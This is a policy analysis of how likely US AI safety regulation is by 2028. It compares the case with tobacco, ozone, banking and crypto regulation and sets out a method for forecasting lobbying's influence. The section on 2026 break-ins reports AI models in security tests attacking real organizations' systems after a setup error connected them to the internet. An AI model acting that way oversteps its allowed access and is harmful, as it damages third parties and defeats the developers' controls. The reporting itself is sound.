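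Such statements are good evidence that the companies knew of the danger, but they don't establish that building a dangerous model is illegal. Legislatures have so far regulated frontier development rather than banning it. California courts can also decline cases under this law that would require them to make complicated policy. A judge who ordered a freeze would have to define which research it covered and supervise compliance, probably for years, while companies outside the case carried on. The nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property themselves. California's supreme court made that easier in 2023 by ruling that an organization can count resources it diverted to fight a practice.

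A complete freeze is therefore unlikely. But if the suit survived long enough for the plaintiffs to demand internal documents, legislators might learn more from those documents than from years of hearings. Companies can't lobby a judge privately as they can a senator, but they can ask lawmakers to change the law behind the case, and a broad federal preemption law might end it.

In September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI progress, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over AI Slowdown Pact* (Tanaka, 2026). If the case advanced, companies would have more reason to avoid voluntary slowdowns and a better argument for asking Congress to impose one.

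### What could be in force by the end of 2028

The easiest measures need no new federal law. California already protects some AI whistleblowers, and other states can copy its law or Connecticut's. The House adopts its rules when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so Democrats could make members publish their meetings with lobbyists within weeks. That would expose their own meetings too, which may be why nobody has done it. Committees can also hire technical staff with their existing budgets.

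More government expertise is likely by 2028, because it costs little and Congress can fund it through spending bills it must pass anyway. Federal whistleblower protection has a fair chance for similar reasons. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced such a bill for AI workers in 2025, so Democrats would have a Republican partner if they revived it.

Stricter lobbying disclosure rules, longer waiting periods and a wider contractor ban would each need 60 Senate votes and probably Trump's signature. Any of them could pass as part of a larger bargain, but none seems likely to before he leaves office in January 2029. Public financing of congressional campaigns is less likely still, because Republicans have opposed it for years.

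Restoring the FEC's quorum would let it rule on the Delaware payments under existing law, but Trump would have to nominate commissioners and the Senate would have to confirm them. Trump has a personal reason to delay, because another pending complaint alleges that he illegally directs MAGA Inc., a super PAC that has raised more than $400 million, according to Campaign Legal Center.

A court will most likely block Montana's initiative before it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The idea will probably spread to other states anyway. Moore says leaders from dozens of states have shown interest, and voters in four states considered measures on money in politics in November, according to TriplePundit's *Montana, Michigan and More U.S. States Vote to Kick Big Money Out* (2026). Several states could pass such laws by 2028 without any of them being enforceable.

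The cap on super PAC gifts could have the largest effect, but it is among the least likely to succeed. Maine would have to win its appeal, persuade the justices who decided *NRSC* to reject *SpeechNow*, and do both within about 18 months. If the Supreme Court ruled for Maine at the end of its term in June 2028, most of that year's congressional primaries would already be over.

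## How have other powerful industries been regulated, and how long did it take?

Congress has sometimes imposed strict rules on powerful industries without first limiting what they could spend on politics, but this has usually taken more than ten years. Tobacco, ozone-depleting chemicals, banking and cryptocurrency are useful comparisons with AI. Each involved a credible warning, a campaign against regulation and an event that put the industry under pressure.

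The table separates the first binding federal rule on a problem from the first one that dealt with the main danger, because decades can pass between them.

| Industry | Credible warning | Event | First binding federal rule | Rule on the main danger | Years from warning to that rule | Years from event to that rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 1964, Surgeon General's report | 1994, leaked company documents | 1965, warning labels | 2009, federal control of the product | 45 | 15 |
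| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974, scientific paper | 1985, ozone hole | 1978, ban on most aerosol uses | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 13 | 2 |
| Banking | 1998, proposal to regulate derivatives | 2008, financial crisis | 2010, Dodd-Frank Act | 2010, Dodd-Frank Act | 12 | 2 |
| Cryptocurrency | 2014, collapse of the Mt. Gox exchange | 2022, collapse of the FTX exchange | 2025, stablecoin law | None yet for exchanges | 12 so far | 4 so far |
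| AI | 2023, experts' statement on extinction risk | 2026, break-ins by AI models | None | None | 3 so far | Under 1 so far |

The starting dates are judgment calls. The Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) counts fifty years of change in tobacco from 1964, but researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer by 1950. Counting from 1950 would make the wait 59 years.

### Tobacco

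Congress acted on the 1964 report within 18 months, but its first laws also protected the industry. The 1965 law put a mild warning on cigarette packs and stopped federal regulators from requiring one in advertisements. A 1969 law banned cigarette advertising on television and radio. The CDC, the federal public health agency, says the 1969 law also prevented states from restricting cigarette advertising for health reasons. Congress didn't give states back part of that power until 2009, which suggests that a weak AI preemption law may take much longer than a few years to fix.

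For decades, tobacco companies publicly disputed that smoking caused cancer and that nicotine was addictive. In 1994, someone sent a professor in California thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's internal documents, which showed that the company had privately called nicotine addictive in 1963. Also in 1994, Mississippi sued the industry to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and other states followed. The states obtained millions more pages through their lawsuits, and in 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years.

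Federal regulation of tobacco still took another decade. A Senate bill failed in 1998, three votes short of ending debate, after the companies spent about $40 million on advertising against it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had tried to regulate cigarettes under existing law, but the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in 2000 that Congress had not given it the authority.

Philip Morris, the market leader, then came out in favor of FDA regulation of tobacco. Its competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would make it harder to challenge the leading brand. The Bush administration threatened a veto in 2008. The House passed the bill again in April 2009 by 298 votes to 112, according to a history titled *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act*, and President Obama signed it that June. This was more than ten years after Congress first tried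 to give the FDA power over tobacco (Krisberg 2009, *Tobacco law a long-awaited victory for public health*).

The Tobacco Control Act has lasted, but regulators have been slow to use it. It lets the FDA regulate how companies make, distribute and market tobacco, but not ban cigarettes outright. A federal appeals court blocked the FDA's graphic warning labels in 2012. The agency did not extend its authority to e-cigarettes until 2016, according to the campaign group Counter Tobacco. *A decade of the Tobacco Control Act* (2019), by Truth Initiative, another campaign group, blames gaps in regulation for an epidemic of e-cigarette use among young people.

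### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, nontoxic chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, asked officials to wait two or three years for more research. It also warned that industries connected to CFCs employed 200,000 Americans, and promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. This history comes from *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), which draws partly on interviews with DuPont officials.

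DuPont said in a 1986 statement that it had expected any damage to be gradual, which seemed to leave time to study the problem without harm. This reasoning was sensible, but it depended on an expectation that turned out to be wrong. Some AI companies now argue similarly that the science of testing models is too young to write into law.

Consumers acted on CFCs before Congress did. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using them in its sprays, and other large companies followed. Federal agencies banned most aerosol uses in 1978. Public interest then faded, the Reagan administration was reluctant to adopt wider rules, and new scientific estimates made the danger look smaller. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes because customers wouldn't pay more for them while CFCs were still available. By the mid-1980s, growth in other uses of CFCs had more than made up for the fall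 in aerosol use.

British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. Nobody knew what had caused it, but the image of a hole frightened people in a way that a gradual decline had not. DuPont endorsed international limits in 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that this was good business. CFCs were barely profitable, and DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. But customers would switch only if governments restricted CFCs, and DuPont feared that without international limits, Congress would impose stricter ones on American producers alone.

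Even after changing its position, DuPont resisted faster action. It wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted ten. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* reports that the company told Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". That September, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by about 2000. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Smith (1998) found that DuPont's industry allies felt betrayed.

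DuPont's executives said that science alone had driven the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had in effect committed itself two years earlier, when it moved toward substitutes. The new findings also made a stricter law more likely, so nobody can fully separate the influence of the science from that of expected regulation.

Governments later made the rules much stricter. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and the United States then moved its deadline up to the end of 1995, with DuPont's encouragement. Congress also taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes DuPont had planned to sell. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that the Montreal Protocol has halted 99 percent of global production of the chemicals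 it controls.

### Banking

In 1998 Brooksley Born, who led the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), suggested regulating privately traded derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or an interest rate. Banks, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve objected. Congress exempted most of these contracts from regulation in 2000.

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and derivatives helped spread losses through the financial system. Twenty-two months later, President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act. The act moved many derivatives into supervised clearinghouses, created a consumer protection bureau, and required stricter supervision of banks with more than $50 billion in assets. Although banks were deeply unpopular, supporters still needed three Republican senators to reach 60 votes.

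Much of the Dodd-Frank Act depended on later rules, which gave banks years to lobby over the details. In 2014 Congress used a spending bill to repeal most of a provision that restricted banks' derivatives trading. Citigroup's lobbyists had helped draft an earlier version of the repeal. In 2018 Congress raised the main threshold for stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had asked for a higher threshold, failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that weaker supervision after the 2018 law had contributed to the failure. In 2025 the Trump administration halted much of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's work, and Congress cut the bureau's maximum funding by almost half.

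The law's clearinghouse rules survived, but once most voters had stopped following the subject, the banks won back much of what they had lost.

### Cryptocurrency

FTX, a leading cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022 owing customers about $8 billion that it didn't have. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the largest donors in American politics. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued several cryptocurrency companies under existing law, but Congress did not pass a law on exchanges. The industry responded by trying to influence who was elected to Congress.

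The crypto industry's main super PAC network, Fairshake, got most of its money from the exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and a16z, which later backed Leading the Future. In 2024 it spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Democratic Senate primary, according to Protos' *How much Fairshake and its affiliates spent in your state*. It also spent about $10 million supporting each of two Democratic Senate candidates, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego. Its largest target was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and it took credit when he lost.

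Fairshake may not deserve credit for Brown's defeat. Trump won Ohio by 11 points and Brown lost by fewer than four, so Brown did better than most Democrats would have. But a legislator who saw Fairshake spend $40 million on one Senate race had reason to be careful, whether or not the ads decided the race.

In July 2025 Trump signed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens that companies promise to redeem for a fixed amount of money, usually a dollar. Issuers must hold safe assets worth at least as much as the tokens they sell. *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026) connects the law to dozens of crypto-friendly lawmakers the industry had helped elect. The rules are binding, but the industry wanted them because they would encourage more people to use stablecoins. The rules would have done little to prevent the collapse of an exchange like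 FTX.

The cryptocurrency industry failed to get the next law it wanted, the Clarity Act, which would have divided oversight of crypto between the SEC and the CFTC, with most going to the CFTC, a much smaller agency. Critics saw this as a way to avoid strict supervision, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). The bill needed 60 votes to advance. On September 15, 2026, it got 49, with 50 against, as Williams (2026) reports in *Trump-Backed Crypto Bill Crashes Into Senate Roadblock*. A handful of Republicans joined the Democrats in opposing it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). Davis-Diver (2026), in *The Big Crypto Whiff*, points out that the bill failed even though the industry had spent more than ever on the midterms.

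Brown ran again in November and won, although cryptocurrency groups spent between $55 million and $64 million, by different estimates, to stop him. Fortune reported that they also spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton in Illinois's Democratic Senate primary. She won the primary and the seat. White calculates that about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost. Cryptocurrency lobbyists are now trying to repair relations with Democrats and meeting "a wall of resentment", according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Crypto Faces a Blue Wave Reckoning* (2026).

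Fairshake's reputation had lasted about two years. It began to weaken before the election, since the Clarity Act failed seven weeks before Brown won. Still, the industry kept the stablecoin law and has a friendly SEC for as long as Trump is president. Ripple's chief legal officer, Stu Alderoty, told Lang and Price that the difference in the industry's position from two years earlier was "night and day". Leading the Future has no comparable victory in Congress.

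### The AI break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during a security test, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had compromised three real organizations. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

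Anthropic says it told the models they had no internet access. A setup mistake had connected them anyway, and neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the tests knew. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, and a much wider scan of its records found nothing else as serious. Models from Meta and Google also entered real companies' systems during tests.

Companies could describe these incidents as testing failures and fix the tests. Within weeks, AI and cybersecurity firms were reconsidering how to run such tests, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). But a bad setup explains only how the models reached the internet, not why they attacked real organizations once there.

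Members of Congress responded quickly to the break-ins. On September 3, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced a bill to set security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing on September 30. He said that Sam Altman had declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, also introduced a bill that would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable when their agents hack someone (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

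At the hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm suggested taking the published accounts of the OpenAI incident and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". He said the result would read like an indictment containing a confession. But current law may not apply to the companies, because federal prosecutors would have to show that a defendant knew the access was unauthorized, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic told a model to attack a real organization. Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department official, said he would not bring such a charge under the present law (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, argued that after several incidents, companies can no longer say they didn't know.

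Other events were pushing Congress the same way. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites sources who said the main motive was an Anthropic researcher's resignation. Thune leads the Senate's Republicans, so his involvement may have mattered more than Hawley's. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

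The administration did not change course at first. A few weeks after the first break-ins, its officials finished the system for testing models' hacking abilities and left it voluntary (Stanciuc 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The September accord was also voluntary, and five months after the first disclosure, Congress had not passed a binding rule.

### The conditions in which industries lose

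Five conditions recur in these cases, though no industry faced all of them.

| Condition | Tobacco | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Banking | Cryptocurrency | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible disaster | No single event | Ozone hole | Financial crisis | FTX | Break-ins, with no reported deaths |
| Split within the industry | Philip Morris backed the 2009 law | DuPont moved before its rivals | Little | Little | Yes, in public positions |
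| Substitute product | No | Yes, and more profitable | No | No | Only in part |
| Exposed documents | Millions of pages | Little | Goldman Sachs emails in 2010 | FTX records at trial | Few so far |
| Concentrated opponent | State attorneys general | DuPont itself, after 1986 | Retailers, on card fees | Banks, on some provisions | Several, mostly worried about other harms |

**Disaster.** The ozone hole changed the politics before it had visibly hurt anyone. A warning can therefore matter without killing people, but it has to be easy to picture and hard to blame on something else. The AI break-ins are fairly easy to picture, but a company can still blame them on a badly configured test. Legislators can also treat a warning as a reason not to slow AI. Liu reports that senators at Hawley's hearing split over whether slowing AI would give China the lead. An attack by a released model would put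 more pressure on the companies because they couldn't blame a test.

Disasters also don't always lead to stricter laws. The 2008 financial crisis led to stricter rules within two years, but the first federal crypto law after FTX's collapse was one the industry wanted. In the financial crisis, banks needed public bailouts and millions of people lost homes or jobs. FTX's collapse mostly hurt the company's customers and investors, and after 2022 the crypto industry rebuilt its influence before its critics could pass a bill.

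AI companies already disagree about regulation, but DuPont had a stronger reason to break with its industry than any frontier developer has today. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and it expected to earn more from the substitutes. OpenAI and Anthropic have no major business besides AI. A developer would be more like DuPont if it had fallen behind, or if it expected to win more customers under a law requiring expensive security.

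A limit on new AI models would be easier to accept than a ban on the whole product, because companies could keep selling the models they already have. But existing models are a weak substitute for new ones, because companies compete to have the best model and investors have paid for future ones. Congress has regulated tobacco and banking without a substitute. Only the ozone rules became steadily stricter, though, partly because producers that had invested in substitutes for CFCs wanted their competitors to stop selling CFCs.

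Tobacco companies' internal documents were so damaging because they contradicted what the companies had said in public. AI companies openly describe their technology as dangerous, so similar internal warnings would be less shocking. Evidence that an AI company had hidden an incident or misled a regulator would do much more damage. On September 29 a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law over the Hugging Face incident. Liu reports that the nonprofit wants a court order rather than money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". If the case gets far enough, the nonprofit could demand internal records of what employees knew about the company's agents.

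**Tobacco companies faced a concentrated opponent.** Individual smokers could not easily fight them, but state attorneys general had lawyers, subpoena power and billions of dollars in health costs to recover. AI companies also have organized opponents, including copyright holders, child-safety groups and communities near data centers, but most of them could get what they want without a rule on frontier safety. A business that lost a large sum to a rogue AI agent, or its insurer, would have a more direct interest in such a rule.

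Control of government also mattered. The tobacco and banking laws passed when Democrats held the White House and both chambers of Congress, with close to 60 senators. From January 2027, Democrats will hold both chambers but not the White House. The Montreal Protocol is the encouraging exception. President Reagan supported it, and the Senate approved it unanimously. By then, the largest American producer of the chemicals it restricted also supported it.

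### How far the comparison can be trusted

These four cases are famous, three of them partly because the government eventually acted. A fairer sample would include industries that avoided the rules their critics wanted. In 2005 Congress protected gun manufacturers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, which largely ruled out the approach that had worked against tobacco companies. The United States still has no national cap on carbon emissions, almost four decades after scientists warned the Senate about global warming in 1988.

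Maxwell and Briscoe predicted in 1997 that climate policy would be harder than protecting the ozone layer, because its costs would fall heavily on a few industries while its benefits would be spread widely. An AI slowdown has the same problem, and no developer has yet found a way to profit from a slowdown as DuPont did from the CFC ban.

With four cases and five conditions, a pattern could easily appear by chance. Some of the conditions may also result from an industry's weakness. DuPont broke with other producers partly because it expected strict regulation anyway. A split among AI companies could likewise mean that they expect to lose, in which case it would help forecasters predict a law without having caused it.

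Congress can also act faster after a disaster than the two-year minimum in this sample suggests. In July 1962 Americans learned how narrowly the country had avoided approving thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Congress passed a stronger drug safety law within three months. Senator Estes Kefauver had already spent years on hearings and had a bill in the Senate. Several frontier AI bills also exist now, so a serious incident in 2027 could lead to a law much faster than the 2008 crisis did.

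AI may still advance faster than Congress can legislate. A law passed two years after the July 2026 break-ins would arrive in the summer of 2028, after the date when the AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human researchers. CFCs and cigarettes changed little while governments argued about them, so late rules still applied to the same products. By the time an AI law takes effect, companies could have models quite different from the ones its drafters had in mind. Faster progress might also bring incidents closer together, giving voters less time to forget one before the next.

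## How should a forecaster include lobbying in an estimate?

A forecaster should estimate a safety rule's chances twice, once assuming that companies keep their present influence and once that something constrains it. She should then weight the two estimates by how likely the constraint is. If she uses only the second, her forecast could easily be twice as high as it should be.

### Forecasts, conditional forecasts and recommendations

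"Congress has a 10 percent chance of requiring safety tests by 2029" is a forecast. "If AI became a top issue for voters, the chance would be 25 percent" is a conditional forecast, which could be right even if AI never became a top issue. "Congress should require safety tests" is a recommendation, which could be good advice even if Congress were almost certain to ignore it.

AI 2040, the scenario that presents Plan A, doesn't fit neatly into any of these. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation but thinks it "plausible enough to aim for", while Alexander calls it "a wish list". A consultant paid by the project to criticize the scenario objected that it is really an optimistic forecast. This format can show in detail how the parts of a good future might fit together, but readers can't tell which events the writers want and which they included for realism. For example, the ending,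 in which people hand control of the world to AIs in 2040, could be the best the writers can imagine, the most realistic of the good endings or the easiest to persuade people to accept. The consultant wanted the project to remove every date after the deal with China.

The scenario's treatment of lobbying has the same problem, because the story assumes that the American government chooses well. The project's published odds for Plan A are a better guide, and they are all well below 50%.

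The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British officials, takes nearly the opposite approach. It describes five possible futures, from a slowdown in AI progress to a rapid takeoff, and leaves out anything the UK government might do about them so that officials can test a policy against each one. Its warning that AI could cause existential harm is therefore conditional on governments not intervening.

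The British scenarios don't have probabilities. When the office made its first set in 2023, experts chose the five they found most diverse and informative from a shortlist of 13, so one takeoff scenario out of five doesn't mean a 20 percent chance of takeoff. Officials can use scenarios like these to design a policy, but a forecaster still has to estimate how likely any government is to adopt it.

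### When it is reasonable to assume constrained lobbying

When the question is whether a plan would work once governments adopted it, a forecaster can reasonably assume that lobbying is constrained. For example, an engineer can study whether inspectors would catch hidden chips without first predicting a Senate vote. If the plan would fail even with cooperative companies, nobody needs to estimate its chances of being adopted. The engineer should state the assumption next to the result so that readers don't mistake the result for a forecast.

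Assuming that lobbying will be constrained can badly distort a comparison between plans. Suppose a slowdown would cut the risk of catastrophe by 40 percent and has a 5 percent chance of adoption, while a testing law would cut the risk by 10 percent and has a 50 percent chance. If governments were sure to adopt either one, the slowdown would cut the risk four times as much. With the chance of adoption included, the slowdown cuts the expected risk by 2 percent and the testing law cuts it by 5 percent. A campaigner might still choose the slowdown, since her campaign could raise its chances and the testing law might not be enough. But her main problem would be getting governments to adopt it, and she wouldn't see that from an estimate that assumed constrained lobbying.

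A forecaster also needs a definition of "constrained" that she can check before she knows the outcome. If the word means only that the companies lost, constrained lobbying leads to strong laws by definition. She could instead ask whether AI will rank among voters' ten most important issues by June 2027, or whether at least three frontier companies will have endorsed the same testing requirement in writing.

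### A worked example

For example, a forecaster might estimate the chance that a federal law will require an independent safety test before a company releases one of the most capable AI models. A bill has to reach a vote, become law and keep the testing requirement, and the government has to start enforcing it by the end of 2028. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and each is the chance of a step if the previous steps have happened.

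| Step | Strong lobbying | Constrained lobbying | Overall chance if lobbying is constrained at this step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bill reaches a vote in both chambers | 0.6 | 0.7 | 8 percent |
| It becomes law | 0.4 | 0.55 | 10 percent |
| The law keeps the testing requirement | 0.5 | 0.75 | 11 percent |
| The government enforces it in time | 0.6 | 0.75 | 9 percent |
| All four steps | 7 percent | 22 percent | |

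With strong lobbying, the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 7 percent. With constrained lobbying, it is 0.7 × 0.55 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 22 percent. The chance of a vote is fairly high in both cases because Democrats will control the schedule from January. The second step is low in both because of a possible veto. The two estimates differ most at the third step because California and New York both dropped outside audits after companies objected, while Illinois kept them.

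Now suppose there is a 25 percent chance that lobbying will be constrained. The estimate becomes 0.25 × 22 percent plus 0.75 × 7 percent, or about 11 percent. A forecaster who assumed lobbying would be constrained would have said 22 percent.

Lobbying matters most at the third step in this example. Constraining it there would multiply the overall chance by 1.5, compared with less than 1.2 at the first step. A forecaster with limited time should therefore study which provisions survive.

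The second step has the most room for improvement. If the bill were certain to become law after a vote, the 7 percent would rise to 18 percent. But much of the difficulty is getting President Trump to sign, and he might refuse even if the companies stopped lobbying.

The chance of constraint has a fairly small effect on the final estimate, which is about 9 percent if that chance is 10 percent and about 14 percent if it is 50 percent. Ordinary mistakes about Congress could matter more. If all four numbers in the strong-lobbying column were 0.1 too high, the correct result would be 3 percent instead of 7. If they were all 0.1 too low, it would be 15 percent.

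If a plan needs the rule to last, the forecaster should add a fifth step: the chance that the rule survives long enough to do its job. If that chance were 70 percent, the 11 percent estimate would fall to about 8 percent.

### Steps that affect one another

A forecaster can multiply the steps only if each probability is estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened. The third step should therefore be the share of new laws that keep a strict provision, but a common mistake is to use the share of bills. Suppose half of the bills that reach a vote still have the testing requirement, and that these have a 20 percent chance of becoming law, compared with 60 percent for the rest. Overall, 40 percent become law, as in the table. But only a quarter of the new laws contain the requirement, because sponsors can get a bill passed by giving up what companies dislike. Using 0.25 for the third step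 instead of 0.5 would cut the estimate for strong lobbying from 7 percent to less than 4 percent.

The odds of passing different steps can also rise together, because public pressure that gets a bill to a vote may also protect its contents. The example therefore works out each column separately before combining them. Averaging the two numbers in each row first and then multiplying would give 9.8 percent instead of 10.8.

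### Disasters and elections

A serious accident would increase public demand for a law, but the greater chance of a strict law would also give companies more reason to lobby. Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the investment firm Raymond James, thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). He may be right, but companies could still lobby quietly over the law's definitions and start date.

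Suppose a disaster raised the chance of a vote to 0.9 and the chance of passage to 0.7, while lobbying kept the last two steps at 0.5 and 0.6. The overall chance would be 19 percent. A forecaster who assumed that the disaster also constrained lobbying over the details would use 0.75 for both of those steps and get 35 percent. If she already gives constraint a 25 percent chance partly because a disaster might happen, she shouldn't raise her estimate again for that possibility.

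Democratic control of Congress is a good reason to raise the estimated chance of a vote in 2027 and 2028, but a much weaker reason to think that voters will keep caring about AI or that companies will fear them in 2029. Hashim expects a strong federal law in early 2027, but he also wrote that 2026 was not "the AI election" and that AI did not seem to decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Newsroom America reports that voters also punished Republicans over high prices, corruption and the conflict with Iran. The cryptocurrency industry's reputation for deciding elections lasted only about two years.

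### Weakened laws and forecasting questions

Forecasting platforms, which collect predictions from many people, have asked about several AI bills, and some of their questions would count a badly weakened law as a success. For example, Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025) asked only whether the RAISE Act would become law before February 7, 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, so the answer was yes, though legislators had already agreed to rewrite most of it. A forecaster could have answered correctly while being wrong about whether the ban on risky releases would survive.

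On Manifold, where most people bet play money, the question *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* once stood at 52 percent. Manifold resolved it as yes in October 2025, after Governor Gavin Newsom had signed SB 53. Legislators had removed audits from the bill, but this did not affect how the question resolved.

Other questions dealt with weakening more carefully. Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* would not have counted a bill "gutted so much that it now essentially does nothing", though it allowed smaller changes. Manifold's *Will California AI bill (SB-1047) be signed into law* asked whether the bill would become law with its requirement that developers be able to shut down a model. Asking both questions lets a forecaster estimate the third step directly. If a bill has a 40 percent chance of becoming law and a 20 percent chance of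 becoming law with the provision, the provision has a 50 percent chance of surviving if the bill becomes law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so both questions resolved to no.

### How well crowds have predicted AI laws

Crowds have generally been right when they expected Congress not to act. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes* asked whether a binding federal law on AI systems or their development would pass before 2026. The crowd put the chance at about 4 percent in May 2025, according to the Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, and at 1 percent at the end. No such law passed.

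By contrast, 25 forecasters on Metaculus' question *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* at one point gave a 65 percent chance for the same deadline. Differences in wording may explain some of this gap. RAND's question excluded the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a bill against publishing intimate images without consent, because it doesn't regulate AI systems themselves. People answering a looser question might have expected a law like that to count.

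Some final forecasts look more impressive than they are because the outcome may already have been known. In Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), 118 forecasters ended with a 1 percent chance that the bill would become law, but Newsom had vetoed it on September 29, 2024, a day before the question closed. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) showed a 3 percent chance that the Senate would put a moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill. That forecast had not changed for a month, so it may date from after the Senate's 99–1 vote to remove the moratorium.

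Forecasters can also be right for the wrong reason. In Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025), one trader argued that people betting the provision would pass had underestimated the Senate's budget rules. Senator Ted Cruz had rewritten the provision to fit those rules, and it failed because too few senators wanted it. A forecaster who watched only the rules after this would be badly prepared for the next attempt.

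Experts have mostly expected little from Congress as well. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* surveyed 24 American specialists in early 2025 and concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. LawAI, a research group, thought that preemption negotiations would most likely fail and that attempts to put a moratorium in the defense bill probably would too. Both have been right so far. But most bills in Congress fail, so a forecaster who always predicts failure will have a good record until a major bill passes. The state record is more mixed, since California and New York both enacted laws in 2025.

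Forecasting crowds have considered stricter federal AI rules less likely than milder ones. In an early snapshot of Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*, traders gave a 43 percent chance of restrictions on deepfakes by January 3, 2027, 23 percent for more liability for AI harms, and 13 percent for restrictions on models above a certain size or amount of computing power. Only 21 people had traded, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But the order makes sense because a limit on large models would cost frontier companies the most.

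Two other questions show how broad a definition of "AI law" can be. The chance in Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* fell from 38 percent to 24 percent in a later snapshot, even though a law that blocked only some kinds of state rule would be enough for a yes. Solflare's listing of *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, from the prediction market Kalshi, showed 32 percent. A law that only banned certain uses of language models or restricted foreign ones would be enough for a yes there. Forecasters should discount both numbers heavily before using them to estimate the chance of mandatory safety testing.

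A court can also block a law after it passes, and the chance of that belongs in the fourth step. Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025) at one point showed a 72 percent chance that a court would block some part of SB 53 by that date. That looks high given a March 2026 ruling on a similar law. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), a judge let California keep enforcing its requirement that developers summarize their training data, because xAI hadn't shown that its challenge was likely to succeed.

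### How much a new sign should change the estimate

When something new happens, the forecaster should ask how much more likely it would be if lobbying were constrained than if it were not. Suppose a committee keeps mandatory testing in a bill after several large companies publicly oppose it. If the chance of this was 60 percent with constrained lobbying and 20 percent with strong lobbying, the forecaster should raise the probability that lobbying is constrained from 25 to 50 percent. The estimate in the worked example would then rise from 11 to 14 percent, before counting the bill's own progress.

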